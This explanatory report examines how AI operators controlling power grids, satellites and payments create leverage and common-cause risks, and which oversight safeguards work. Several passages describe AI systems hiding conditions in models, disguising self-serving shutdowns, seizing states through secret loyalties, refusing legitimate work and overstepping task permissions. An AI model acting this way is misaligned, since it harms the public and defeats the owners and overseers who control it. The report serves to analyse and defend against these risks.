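| Update | The supplier can list the changed functions | Behaviour can change in situations nobody thought to test |

Outages and government orders are the most familiar of these. AI makes them more damaging mainly because one company may serve many owners and its work is hard to take over at short notice. AI changes theft more, because someone who takes over an AI operator's system gets software that can already operate the network, whereas the attackers in Ukraine had to operate the breakers themselves.

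AI changes the risk from a company's deliberate decisions most, because fewer people have to take part and they leave less evidence. According to Babel, the alleged order to cut Starlink coverage went through an engineer and other employees, some of whom were shocked. An AI operator could get a similar result by changing a model's instructions or training data, and the few people who knew might never see the effect. The researchers who examined the Newag trains could point to specific conditions in the program, but current methods can't reliably find a hidden condition among the billions of numbers that store a trained model's behaviour.

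Conflicts of interest in the electricity industry are much older than AI. In January 2001, during California's power shortages, a trader at the energy company Enron called a power plant in Nevada and asked the staff to invent a reason to shut it down. Investigators could prove this because Enron recorded its traders' calls. If an AI system had learned that such shutdowns were profitable, it could have scheduled one as maintenance without leaving a recorded call as evidence.

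## Why is control by a single private company a security and sovereignty concern?

Enron's traders profited from California's grid, but the government could overrule the company, although doing so took months. Federal regulators limited wholesale prices across the western United States in June 2001, and three of the traders later pleaded guilty to crimes.

*Sovereignty* here means a state's ability to make the final decision about an essential service and enforce it. A private company can own and run a grid without weakening the state's sovereignty, provided it has to obey when a lawful government orders a line back into service. If the company keeps the power off despite that order, the company has made the final decision.

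The worry about depending on one AI operator rests on an argument in four steps.

1. The service is essential, so the country can't do without it for long.
2. The company can change the service or stop it.
3. The state can't quickly replace the company.
4. The company therefore has leverage over the state, and may never need to use it openly.

### When dependence becomes leverage

An AI system that helps supply an essential service such as electricity may not be essential itself. If GridCompanion stopped working, dispatchers in Munich would go back to using their older tools for load-flow calculations. The AI operator's role becomes essential only when the service would fail without it, as with the system that sends 600 setpoint changes in one evening. According to public accounts, most AI tools in control rooms are still far from being essential.

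Suppliers can stop a service, as Microsoft did to the Indian refiner Nayara, but their ability to do so depends on where the software runs. A supplier can stop a model in its own data centre at any time, while a copy on a grid operator's computers keeps running unless it needs regular permission from the supplier.

The company's leverage depends most on how long replacing it would take. If a stoppage costs a country $200 million a day and a replacement takes 90 days, the total is $18 billion. If the grid operator's staff can take over within two days, the total is at most $400 million. Refusing the company a tax exemption worth $1 billion could therefore cost more than granting it in the first case but not in the second, although the company has the same access in both.

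This calculation assumes the government believes the threat. A company that turned off a country's power would lose a large customer and probably its licence, and its managers might go to prison. These consequences make an open threat unlikely, especially from a domestic company. A foreign company has less to fear from local courts, and its home government may protect it or give it orders.

A company can influence a government without threatening it. A minister may postpone fining the company, for example, because its supply contract is up for renewal. Ukraine's president still needed Elon Musk's permission in 2026 for some military uses of Starlink, which limited his options whether or not anyone threatened him. This influence is hard to detect, because a government that never quarrels with its supplier may be independent or may have learned to avoid quarrels.

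### One fault in several networks

When several systems depend on one supplier, a single fault can also disable them all. Suppose a country's power grid, satellite ground stations and payment system each fail badly in 1% of years, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one year in a million. If one AI operator then takes control of all three, and a fault in its software stops them together in 0.1% of years, joint failure becomes about a thousand times more likely.

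The manager of any single network would hardly notice the shared fault, because it raises that network's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. About 9% of each network's failures come from the shared fault, a share safety engineers call the *beta factor*. Improving the networks one at a time does little to prevent joint failure. If engineers reduced each network's separate failures to a tenth, the networks would still fail together in about 0.1% of years, because the shared fault causes nearly all joint failures.

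Real networks are never fully independent, because storms, wars and fuel shortages can hit all three, whoever runs them. If such events already stopped all three in 0.05% of years, the shared fault would triple the risk instead of multiplying it by a thousand. But separate failures in the same year may be months apart, while a faulty update can stop all three networks in the same minute, leaving none of them able to help restore the others.

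They need that help, because each network depends on the others.

| What fails | Effect on electricity | Effect on satellite ground stations | Effect on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | | Antennas run on batteries and generators until the fuel is gone | Card terminals and cash machines stop; bank data centres switch to generators |
| Satellite links and time signals | Some remote plants lose contact with the control room; clocks that time-stamp measurements drift | | Clocks that time-stamp transactions drift |
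| Payments | Plants and repair crews have trouble buying fuel and parts | Stations have trouble buying fuel | |

The backups depend on the other networks still working. A ground station with fuel for 48 hours can keep running if a delivery arrives on the second day. If payments have also stopped, the fuel company may be unable to take the order, and its pumps need electricity too. A payment failure alone would take longer to affect the grid, because suppliers often deliver on credit for a few days.

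No company is known to run AI control for all three kinds of network. The best real example of a shared software fault is a small security update that disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals after the American company CrowdStrike sent it to customers on 19 July 2024. The update made CrowdStrike's program check a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. The program then read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption spread widely because many important organisations used those computers.

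CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of the program so that others would discover faults first, but that setting did not cover this type of update. An AI operator could create the same gap by letting a grid company keep an old model while changing the model's instructions or filters for all customers at once.

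The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that one supplier's fault can spread around the world in an hour. It caused no widespread blackout and damaged no heavy equipment, but it doesn't show what would happen if the faulty software also controlled circuit breakers.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large systems can also fail in the same week by coincidence. The Microsoft 365 office service broke down on 12 November 2026 and took nearly 24 hours to recover, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. On 16 November, payments were slow at JPMorgan Chase, a large American bank, and a separate fault delayed United Airlines flights.

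Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought a superintelligence might be responsible for the incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin himself called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?* reports that Microsoft said its failure had nothing to do with AI or agents.

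Each outage had a different reported cause. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* says that a bug introduced in July left more than 80% of Microsoft 365's gateway servers unresponsive. ConsumerAffairs' *Bank and United Airlines outages extend a string of infrastructure disruptions* says that excess data traffic destabilised old equipment at the FAA, and that investigators looked at an Arkansas site where a contractor had been installing a router. Chase blamed a software bug of its own. These explanations come from the organisations that failed, and the FAA's is preliminary, but nobody has produced evidence of a link between the outages.

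Such a week could happen by chance. If 40 large organisations each have one newsworthy outage every two years, there are 20 a year. If they occur at random, the chance of three or more in a given five-day period is about 0.28%. A year has 73 such periods, so a cluster like this would occur about once every five years without a common cause.

Within each network, however, a single fault spread widely. The FAA's problem affected 17 of the 22 major control centres, and about 9,200 flights were cancelled that day. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026) reports that Chase's bug could delay payments at other banks when Chase was the other party to the transaction. Investigators therefore need the record of what each system did before they can tell a shared fault from a coincidence. If one AI operator served all the failed systems, it would hold much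 of that record.

### A Chinese stake in the Philippine grid

The Philippines has argued for years over the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP), a private company that has run the transmission grid since 2009 and could, in theory, turn off the country's power. State Grid Corporation of China, which belongs to the Chinese state, owns 40% of NGCP.

In 2019 CNN described an internal report for Philippine lawmakers, which warned that only Chinese engineers had access to key parts of the country's power grid and that Beijing could in theory order a shutdown remotely. The report also said there was no history of such an attack. The National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP) has long maintained that Filipinos control the grid's operations. Suspicion persists as the two countries quarrel over the South China Sea, and in October 2026 the Daily Tribune editorial *Our grid has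 a China problem* raised the fear of sabotage again.

A 40% stake in NGCP gives its owner votes and influence over appointments, but opening a breaker requires an account on the control system or a way to change its software. A supplier with no shares could have both. Public evidence establishes who owns NGCP but not who holds its administrator passwords, so it doesn't settle who could open its breakers.

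The Philippine state has had trouble increasing its influence over the grid. Lelis (2026) reports in *What NGCP loses in failed Maharlika deal* that the country's sovereign wealth fund planned to invest 19.7 billion pesos in NGCP, the grid company, but the deal collapsed. New rules do allow other companies to finance and build transmission projects, and *ERC opens transmission projects to non-NGCP builders* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that commentators saw this as the end of NGCP's monopoly. The rules also cover handing finished projects over to the transmission network provider, which is NGCP. Except for some point-to-point lines, they make it easier to replace NGCP as a builder than as the grid's operator.

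### Remote access to solar inverters

Europe has a similar concern about the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Manufacturers connect to them over the internet to install updates and fix faults, and can often use the same connection to change or stop an inverter's output. Chinese companies supply most of the inverters that Europe installs, and Huawei and Sungrow are by far the largest of them.

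A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, found that someone who took control of 3 GW of solar inverters could seriously affect Europe's grid. It also found that more than a dozen manufacturers, Western as well as Chinese, each had remote access to considerably more than that. The number of manufacturers matters as much as their nationality, because criminals could break into any of them.

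The 3 GW threshold equals Europe's reference incident, the sudden loss its grid is designed to withstand, so losing that much would not necessarily cause a blackout by itself. Installed capacity also overstates how much power an attacker could remove, because 10 GW of panels produce only 3 GW at 30% output and nothing at night. The risk would be much more serious if a manufacturer had remote access to 100 GW, or if an attacker repeatedly switched inverters on and off or changed their effect on local voltage.

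It is well established that manufacturers can control inverters remotely, but there is less evidence that this ability has been misused. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were disabled. The incident looks like a commercial dispute in which customers lost the use of their equipment, not an attack on a country's grid. Reuters also reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, but its sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers.

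A government can reasonably limit a company's remote access because of what the company could do with it, much as a bank requires two signatures from employees it trusts. Some European governments have begun to restrict such access by law. But punishing a company requires evidence of actual misuse. The dispute between the US military and Anthropic centered on this difference between capability and misuse.

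### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain security risk or use a wartime production law to force it to provide its services. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred companies that supply the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

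Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, one of his officials, warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter its model during a war. He later added that Anthropic had told the military to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that the military faces serious uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

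Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

#### The rulings so far

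Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law he used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

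Her findings about the technology are useful to infrastructure owners. Anthropic delivered a fixed copy of its model to the Department or a contractor, and after that could not alter the copy, shut it down or see what users typed. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The Department and its cloud providers also tested every new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this account, and by the end of the case it had largely dropped its claim about a hidden way in.

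The government won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

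The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, but it read the second law as requiring only a reasonable judgment that a risk exists. The dissenting judge thought both laws require hostile intent.

The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin had looked at what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The episode is decent evidence that a model can refuse legitimate work, but weak evidence that its developer would deliberately use refusals against a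 customer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raises no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

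#### What the dispute means for infrastructure

Judge Lin examined what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, which was nothing, whereas the appeals court was concerned with what the company could build into it beforehand. A grid operator that installs a fixed copy of a model is therefore safe from a remote shutdown, but the model could still refuse an instruction because of how it was trained. For example, a model trained strongly to avoid harming people might refuse to cut power to one district even when that was the only way to keep the rest of the grid running. Testers can find some such refusals before installation, but only in situations they think of.

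Most of the evidence from the dispute also suggests that the state had more leverage than the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and the Department set a deadline of 180 days to remove the company's products. With alternatives and half a year to switch, the state kept the final decision, and Anthropic could not prevent its removal. A control room that needed a new setpoint within five minutes could not wait half a year to replace its supplier.

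Government pressure on the company is also a danger. Judge Lin found in her ruling that the government had tried to make an example of a supplier that publicly disagreed with it. An AI operator that expected such treatment might be too frightened to refuse an improper order, such as one to cut off a city or freeze an opponent's payments.

### Satellites and AI models under one owner

Elon Musk's SpaceX runs Starlink and launches satellites for the US government. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX therefore controls both a global communications network and a leading family of AI models. There is no public evidence that Grok controls Starlink's satellites or can send commands to a customer's power grid.

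Customers who rely on both Grok and Starlink would be the most exposed. A remote wind farm that used Grok to choose its setpoints and Starlink to receive them could lose both in a single dispute with the company that controls them. Starlink would be harder to replace than Grok. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave it four suppliers of AI models. Starlink's competitors have far fewer satellites in orbit, and a country can't launch thousands of its own in a few months.

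A dispute in June 2025 showed how much the US government depended on SpaceX. President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded that SpaceX would begin to retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the statement within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

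SpaceX did not stop any service, but the government learned that it could not easily carry out its own threat. SpaceX also depended on the government, which is one of its largest customers. A smaller country that buys only a few thousand Starlink connections has no comparable influence over the company.

### Could a small group use AI to take over a state?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine the most extreme possibility, which is that a small group uses AI to seize a state. Seizing a state by force has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power without their consent. The group might be an AI company's leaders, a head of government or military officers.

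The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone might secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and that hidden loyalty could pass to later models and spread through the government. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

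Infrastructure has played a part in coups before. When the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in 1917, they quickly occupied the telephone exchange, the power station and the State Bank. But the bank's employees refused for weeks to release money to the new government. An AI system that controlled the payments might not have refused, particularly if the plotters had written its instructions.

Control of infrastructure would probably not be enough by itself for a group to seize power. Blacking out the capital would also cut power to the group's own supporters, and an army can keep operating on generators. Cutting off only opponents would be more useful. With write access to communications and payments, the group could keep its own phones and accounts working while an opponent's failed, and blame a technical fault.

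Davidson and colleagues offer an argument about future systems, not evidence that anyone is preparing such a coup. Such a coup would require AI that can reliably replace large numbers of skilled people, and institutions that have already handed their work over to it. Current agents, which still need engineers to check their grid studies, are far from that reliable. Part of the argument applies before then, because every time an infrastructure owner replaces a team of dispatchers with an AI system, it removes people who could have refused an illegal order.

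### The case for large private suppliers

Control by a single company is a greater concern than private ownership itself. Private companies have run essential services for more than a century, and few people consider it a loss of sovereignty that investor-owned utilities serve roughly 70% of electricity customers in the United States. There are well over a hundred of these utilities, each with its own region, its own staff and equipment that it can't take abroad, and state regulators set most of their prices. If one AI operator supplied the control software for most of them, utilities that now fail separately could fail together.

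State control does not solve the problem either. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off the country's internet during mass protests by ordering private providers to shut it down. Heads of government are also among the potential plotters in the Forethought paper. A state that ran the grid, the satellites and the payment system with one AI model would have the same common-cause risk as a private company, and its citizens would have one fewer independent institution to appeal to.

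A large supplier can also be more secure than a municipal utility, which usually can't afford specialists to watch for attacks all night. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let public bodies keep their data in foreign clouds. Amazon and Microsoft helped move important records out of reach of Russian missiles.

How much a large supplier's lower failure rate is worth depends on how much damage a joint failure would do. Suppose ten grid companies each run their own systems and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure per year, for an average of 0.2 company failures a year. If a large supplier serves all ten and has a 0.2% chance of failing per year, the average is 0.02 company failures a year, though all ten fail whenever the supplier does. By this measure, the large supplier is ten times safer.

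The measure assumes that ten simultaneous failures do ten times the harm of one. Even if they do more, the large supplier is still the better choice unless a joint failure does more than 100 times as much harm as a single one. That is hard to imagine for office email but quite possible on a grid, where reserves that easily cover one loss may not cover ten at once.

### Which features decide the matter?

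The cases differ in how fast a state could replace the company, how much would fail together, how quickly harm would follow, and who could overrule it. They differ less in who owns the company.

| Case | Time to replace | What could fail together | Time for people to react | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | About six months, with alternatives available | Systems of one department and its contractors | Varies with the use | The US government and courts |
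| Starlink | Years for a comparable network | Communications in many countries | Minutes | Mainly the US government |
| Philippine grid | Unclear, probably long | One country's electricity | Seconds to minutes | The Philippine government, if it can operate the system |
| Solar inverters in Europe | Years to replace the devices, less to block remote access | Solar output in many countries | Seconds | European governments, though some manufacturers are abroad |

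A company's leverage over a grid operator depends largely on how hard the company is to replace. If the operator could replace it within a day, even a very large company would have little bargaining power. Replacing it requires trained staff as well as software, since a second supplier is of no use if nobody at the grid operator knows how to connect its system.

For accidents and stolen credentials, the number of networks a company controls and how fast they can fail matter more than how hard the company is to replace. Even a perfect replacement that takes an hour to start would not have stopped the 24-second failure sequence in Spain. A company that schedules antennas for one satellite owner is therefore a smaller concern than one that adjusts voltages across a continent, even if both are equally hard to replace.

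*Accountability* matters most when the company makes small, repeated decisions in its own favour, such as how to allocate antenna time or which of two safe remedies to use on an overloaded line. These decisions set off no alarms, and the state sees no reason to replace the company. A regulator can correct the pattern only if it can obtain the company's records and has the power to act on them. It may be unable to obtain a foreign company's records, and it may not request a domestic company's records if the government finds the company too useful.

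## Which safeguards work, and against which failures?

A regulator with access to a company's records may be able to show, months later, that an AI operator favoured itself. An infrastructure owner also needs safeguards that stop a harmful command before it takes effect, or limit the damage until someone notices.

### What nine government agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise owners to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. For cases where AI is still the best choice, four of their recommendations directly concern write access.

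They want the control network to push data out to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need a standing connection into the network. Intruders could use such a connection to reach the equipment, even if the AI system only reads data through it. An AI system that receives data over a one-way link can make recommendations but can't act on them. To let it act, the owner has to open a path inwards, but that path can be very narrow. For the wind farm, it could accept only a plant's name, a number of megawatts and a time.

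The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. This allows some automatic control, but the agencies don't specify how much.

Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to set thresholds for switching, so that a dispatcher doesn't have to decide during an emergency whether the AI system's results have become too poor to rely on.

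The agencies' strictest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies mean physical safety, so the advice clearly covers a decision to keep an overheating generator running. It is less clear whether it covers deciding how much reserve power to hold for tomorrow, which endangers people only if a blackout follows.

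The agencies don't estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, so owners need other evidence to judge that. More evidence is available on human approval than on most other safeguards.

### When human approval works

Human approval can stop a wrong command of any size, because the command does nothing until a dispatcher confirms it. But the dispatcher has to recognise that the command is wrong, and that takes time, attention and independent information.

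The AI system in the earlier example sends 600 setpoint changes in a four-hour evening peak, so one dispatcher would have 24 seconds to check each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the owner needs five dispatchers. Alternatively, conventional automation could make the 570 smallest changes within fixed limits, which would give one dispatcher eight minutes to check each of the other 30.

People also pay less attention as they confirm one request after another, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as "approval fatigue". If a dispatcher reviews 600 proposals an evening and one in 1,000 is dangerous, about 18 dangerous proposals will come up in 30 evenings. A dispatcher who catches 90% of them lets about two through, while one who is too tired to catch more than 20% lets about 14 through.

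Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, because they lose the skills and awareness they need to intervene. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers. A dispatcher's work differs in important ways, since a programmer can usually rerun the code after a mistake.

Extra time to review an AI system's proposed action doesn't help if the approval screen repeats the system's false readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate temperature, vibration or voltage readings.

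Small details of screen design can also affect decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A control room therefore encourages approval if dispatchers can approve a suggestion with one click but are asked for a written reason when they refuse.

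### How often do people accept wrong advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

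| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these images right. The figures don't apply directly to a control room, partly because the product was simulated and a real tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose its users' trust.

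Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in about 7% of cases in a study of pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI system but did not make the bias more frequent. There may have been too few cases to detect a difference.

The participants and the task may explain part of this variation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid people online to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. When experts did work like their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for control rooms, but the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

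Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample of cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, was less prone to the bias than the general public. But cadets differ from the public in other ways too, so training may not explain the result. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study that provides better evidence. Researchers told some participants about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and those participants did better than the control group.

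### Experiments with control-room staff

Studies of power grid operators suggest that they are more likely to distrust a new AI tool than to follow it blindly. According to *Black Lightning*, a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, grid operators are generally sceptical of new tools.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a tool that recommends how to protect a grid against the failure of a component. On three days, one experienced engineer worked in a simulated control room, solving each problem both with and without the tool in trials of about ten minutes. His results did not differ significantly, partly because he often ignored the recommendations. The tool identified places in the grid by number, while operators use substation names, and some of its proposals departed from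 normal practice. With only one participant, the trial is more useful for finding design faults than for predicting how others would behave.

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) describes later experiments in which operations engineering staff worked on a standard model grid. Each solution received a penalty score for the cost and risk of its control actions. People with the tool did better than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, which suggests that human review helped. They did at least as well as people without the tool in 57% of scenarios, and worse in the other 43%.

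TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has gone further and put an advisory AI tool, GridOptions, in its control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several ways to relieve overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each. The operator has to compare them, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than approving a single proposal. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks. None failed, four needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100, though their trust in AI averaged only 69.

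These scores show that the operators could use GridOptions, but not that they would catch its mistakes, because the test included no poor advice from the AI. Viebahn and colleagues suggest including some in future tests and note that stress might change the results.

Experiments in other kinds of control room have had conflicting results on whether automation makes people less aware of what is happening. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but operators could become too dependent on it and understand the situation less well. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. More automation made them more aware of the situation, and they did not do worse when it failed.

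The nuclear result challenges the "lumberjack effect", the idea that people who rely on more automation do worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test the effect properly. The dispute makes it unclear whether highly trained crews lose their skills as quickly as people in simpler experiments, but it gives little reason to assume that dispatchers will keep skills they never practise.

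How the automation fails also matters. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a simulated control task in which a decision aid worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer reduced participants' accuracy far more. If dispatchers react the same way and can still do the work without the AI system, switching it off when it is in doubt is usually safer than leaving it on and warning them to be careful.

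None of these experiments reproduced the most worrying case, in which an AI system gives good advice for a year and then makes a dangerous proposal during a storm. An owner can test for this by occasionally putting a wrong proposal in the approval queue and having the software block it even if the dispatcher approves it. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If dispatchers approve three of ten such proposals, the owner learns that their approval is a weak safeguard before a real mistake gets through.

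### Limits that don't depend on the AI system

Some safeguards work even if the AI system is wrong and the dispatcher believes it. They have to run on equipment that the infrastructure owner controls, since an AI operator could change a limit that exists only in its own program.

#### Independent protection

Protection devices work no matter who sent the harmful command, but they mainly prevent damage to equipment and can't guarantee that customers keep their power. In Spain, plants that disconnected at high voltage made the blackout spread.

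This safeguard also fails if the AI system can change the protection settings, so the owner should deny the AI system's account access to them. The owner can also require an engineer to turn a physical key at the device before it will accept new settings. The engineer then has to travel to each site, which is slow but makes it very difficult to load the same wrong setting across a region in one night.

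#### Caps on size and speed

A cap limits how much an AI system can change in a given time. Suppose the control-room software allows it to change output by at most 50 MW a minute. If staff detect a fault and cut the system off four minutes after the first wrong command, it can have changed at most:

50 MW per minute × 4 minutes = 200 MW

A large grid can easily absorb 200 MW. The calculation holds only if the AI system has no other way to move equipment, such as editing a line limit that another program acts on, and if other sites don't make the same mistake at the same time. If 15 companies on one grid use the same faulty model, each under its own 50 MW cap, they can move 3,000 MW in four minutes, which equals Europe's reference incident. A cap for the whole grid would need someone to add up the changes at all 15.

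The four minutes must include the time it takes to stop the system. If staff notice the fault after four minutes but need two more minutes to find the person authorized to cancel the account, the limit rises to 300 MW.

The software should add the sizes of increases and decreases together. Otherwise, lowering a wind farm's output by 1,000 MW and raising a gas plant's by 1,000 MW would count as no change, though it could badly overload the line between them. Under this rule, the 50 MW shift that relieved the overloaded line in the first example uses 100 MW of the allowance and takes two minutes. A 500 MW shift during a storm would take 20 minutes, so dispatchers need a way to make large changes themselves.

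Caps can also be built into the devices. Since 2022 Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a scheduled switch. If 430,000 cars received the same signal, their 3 GW of demand would be added at about 300 MW a minute instead of all at once.

Capping the rate of changes also limits how far an error can spread among satellites. If ground software could send a new time correction to only one satellite an hour, an error that took eight hours to detect would reach about eight of 30 satellites. But a cap does little about errors that grow slowly. Reserves that shrink by 5 MW a week never come near a limit of 50 MW a minute, and only a test of the reserves would reveal the loss.

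#### Narrow and expiring permissions

Narrow permissions are the most direct protection against an agent that goes beyond its task, because they don't depend on whether the agent follows its instructions. For example, an AI system that books antenna time doesn't need permission to change customers' priorities. Without that permission, the agent in the earlier example would have received an error when it tried to raise its own customer's weight.

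Permissions should also expire. If an AI system needs to control power plants only during storms, and storms last 40 hours a year, a permission that ends after each storm is active for less than 0.5% of the year. A thief who steals the credential on a calm day can't use it to control the plants. An expiry date could also have limited the mistake at the US Treasury, where an engineer's account had unintended permission to alter payment data for a day.

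An AI system's permission can expire partway through a change, for instance after it has lowered one power plant's output but before it has raised another's. The control software should therefore warn the dispatcher before the permission expires and block any change that the AI system won't have time to finish.

#### Two-person authorisation

Banks often require two people to approve a large payment, and grid operators could require the same for an AI system's riskiest commands. This works well against a dishonest employee, who would have to persuade a colleague to take part.

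Requiring two people to approve an action is weaker protection against a mistake by the AI system. If each person independently misses 20% of wrong proposals, together they miss 4%. But if both rely on the same misleading screen, they may miss nearly 20%. *Check the box!* reports that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The second person is more likely to catch a mistake if they work from different data and don't know what the first has decided.

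#### Delays before irreversible acts

A delay gives people time to stop an action that would be hard to undo. In February 2016 thieves sent 35 orders to transfer nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank paid five, worth $101 million, but held the other 30 for review and never paid them. The orders had come through the central bank's usual channel, so checking who sent them was not enough.

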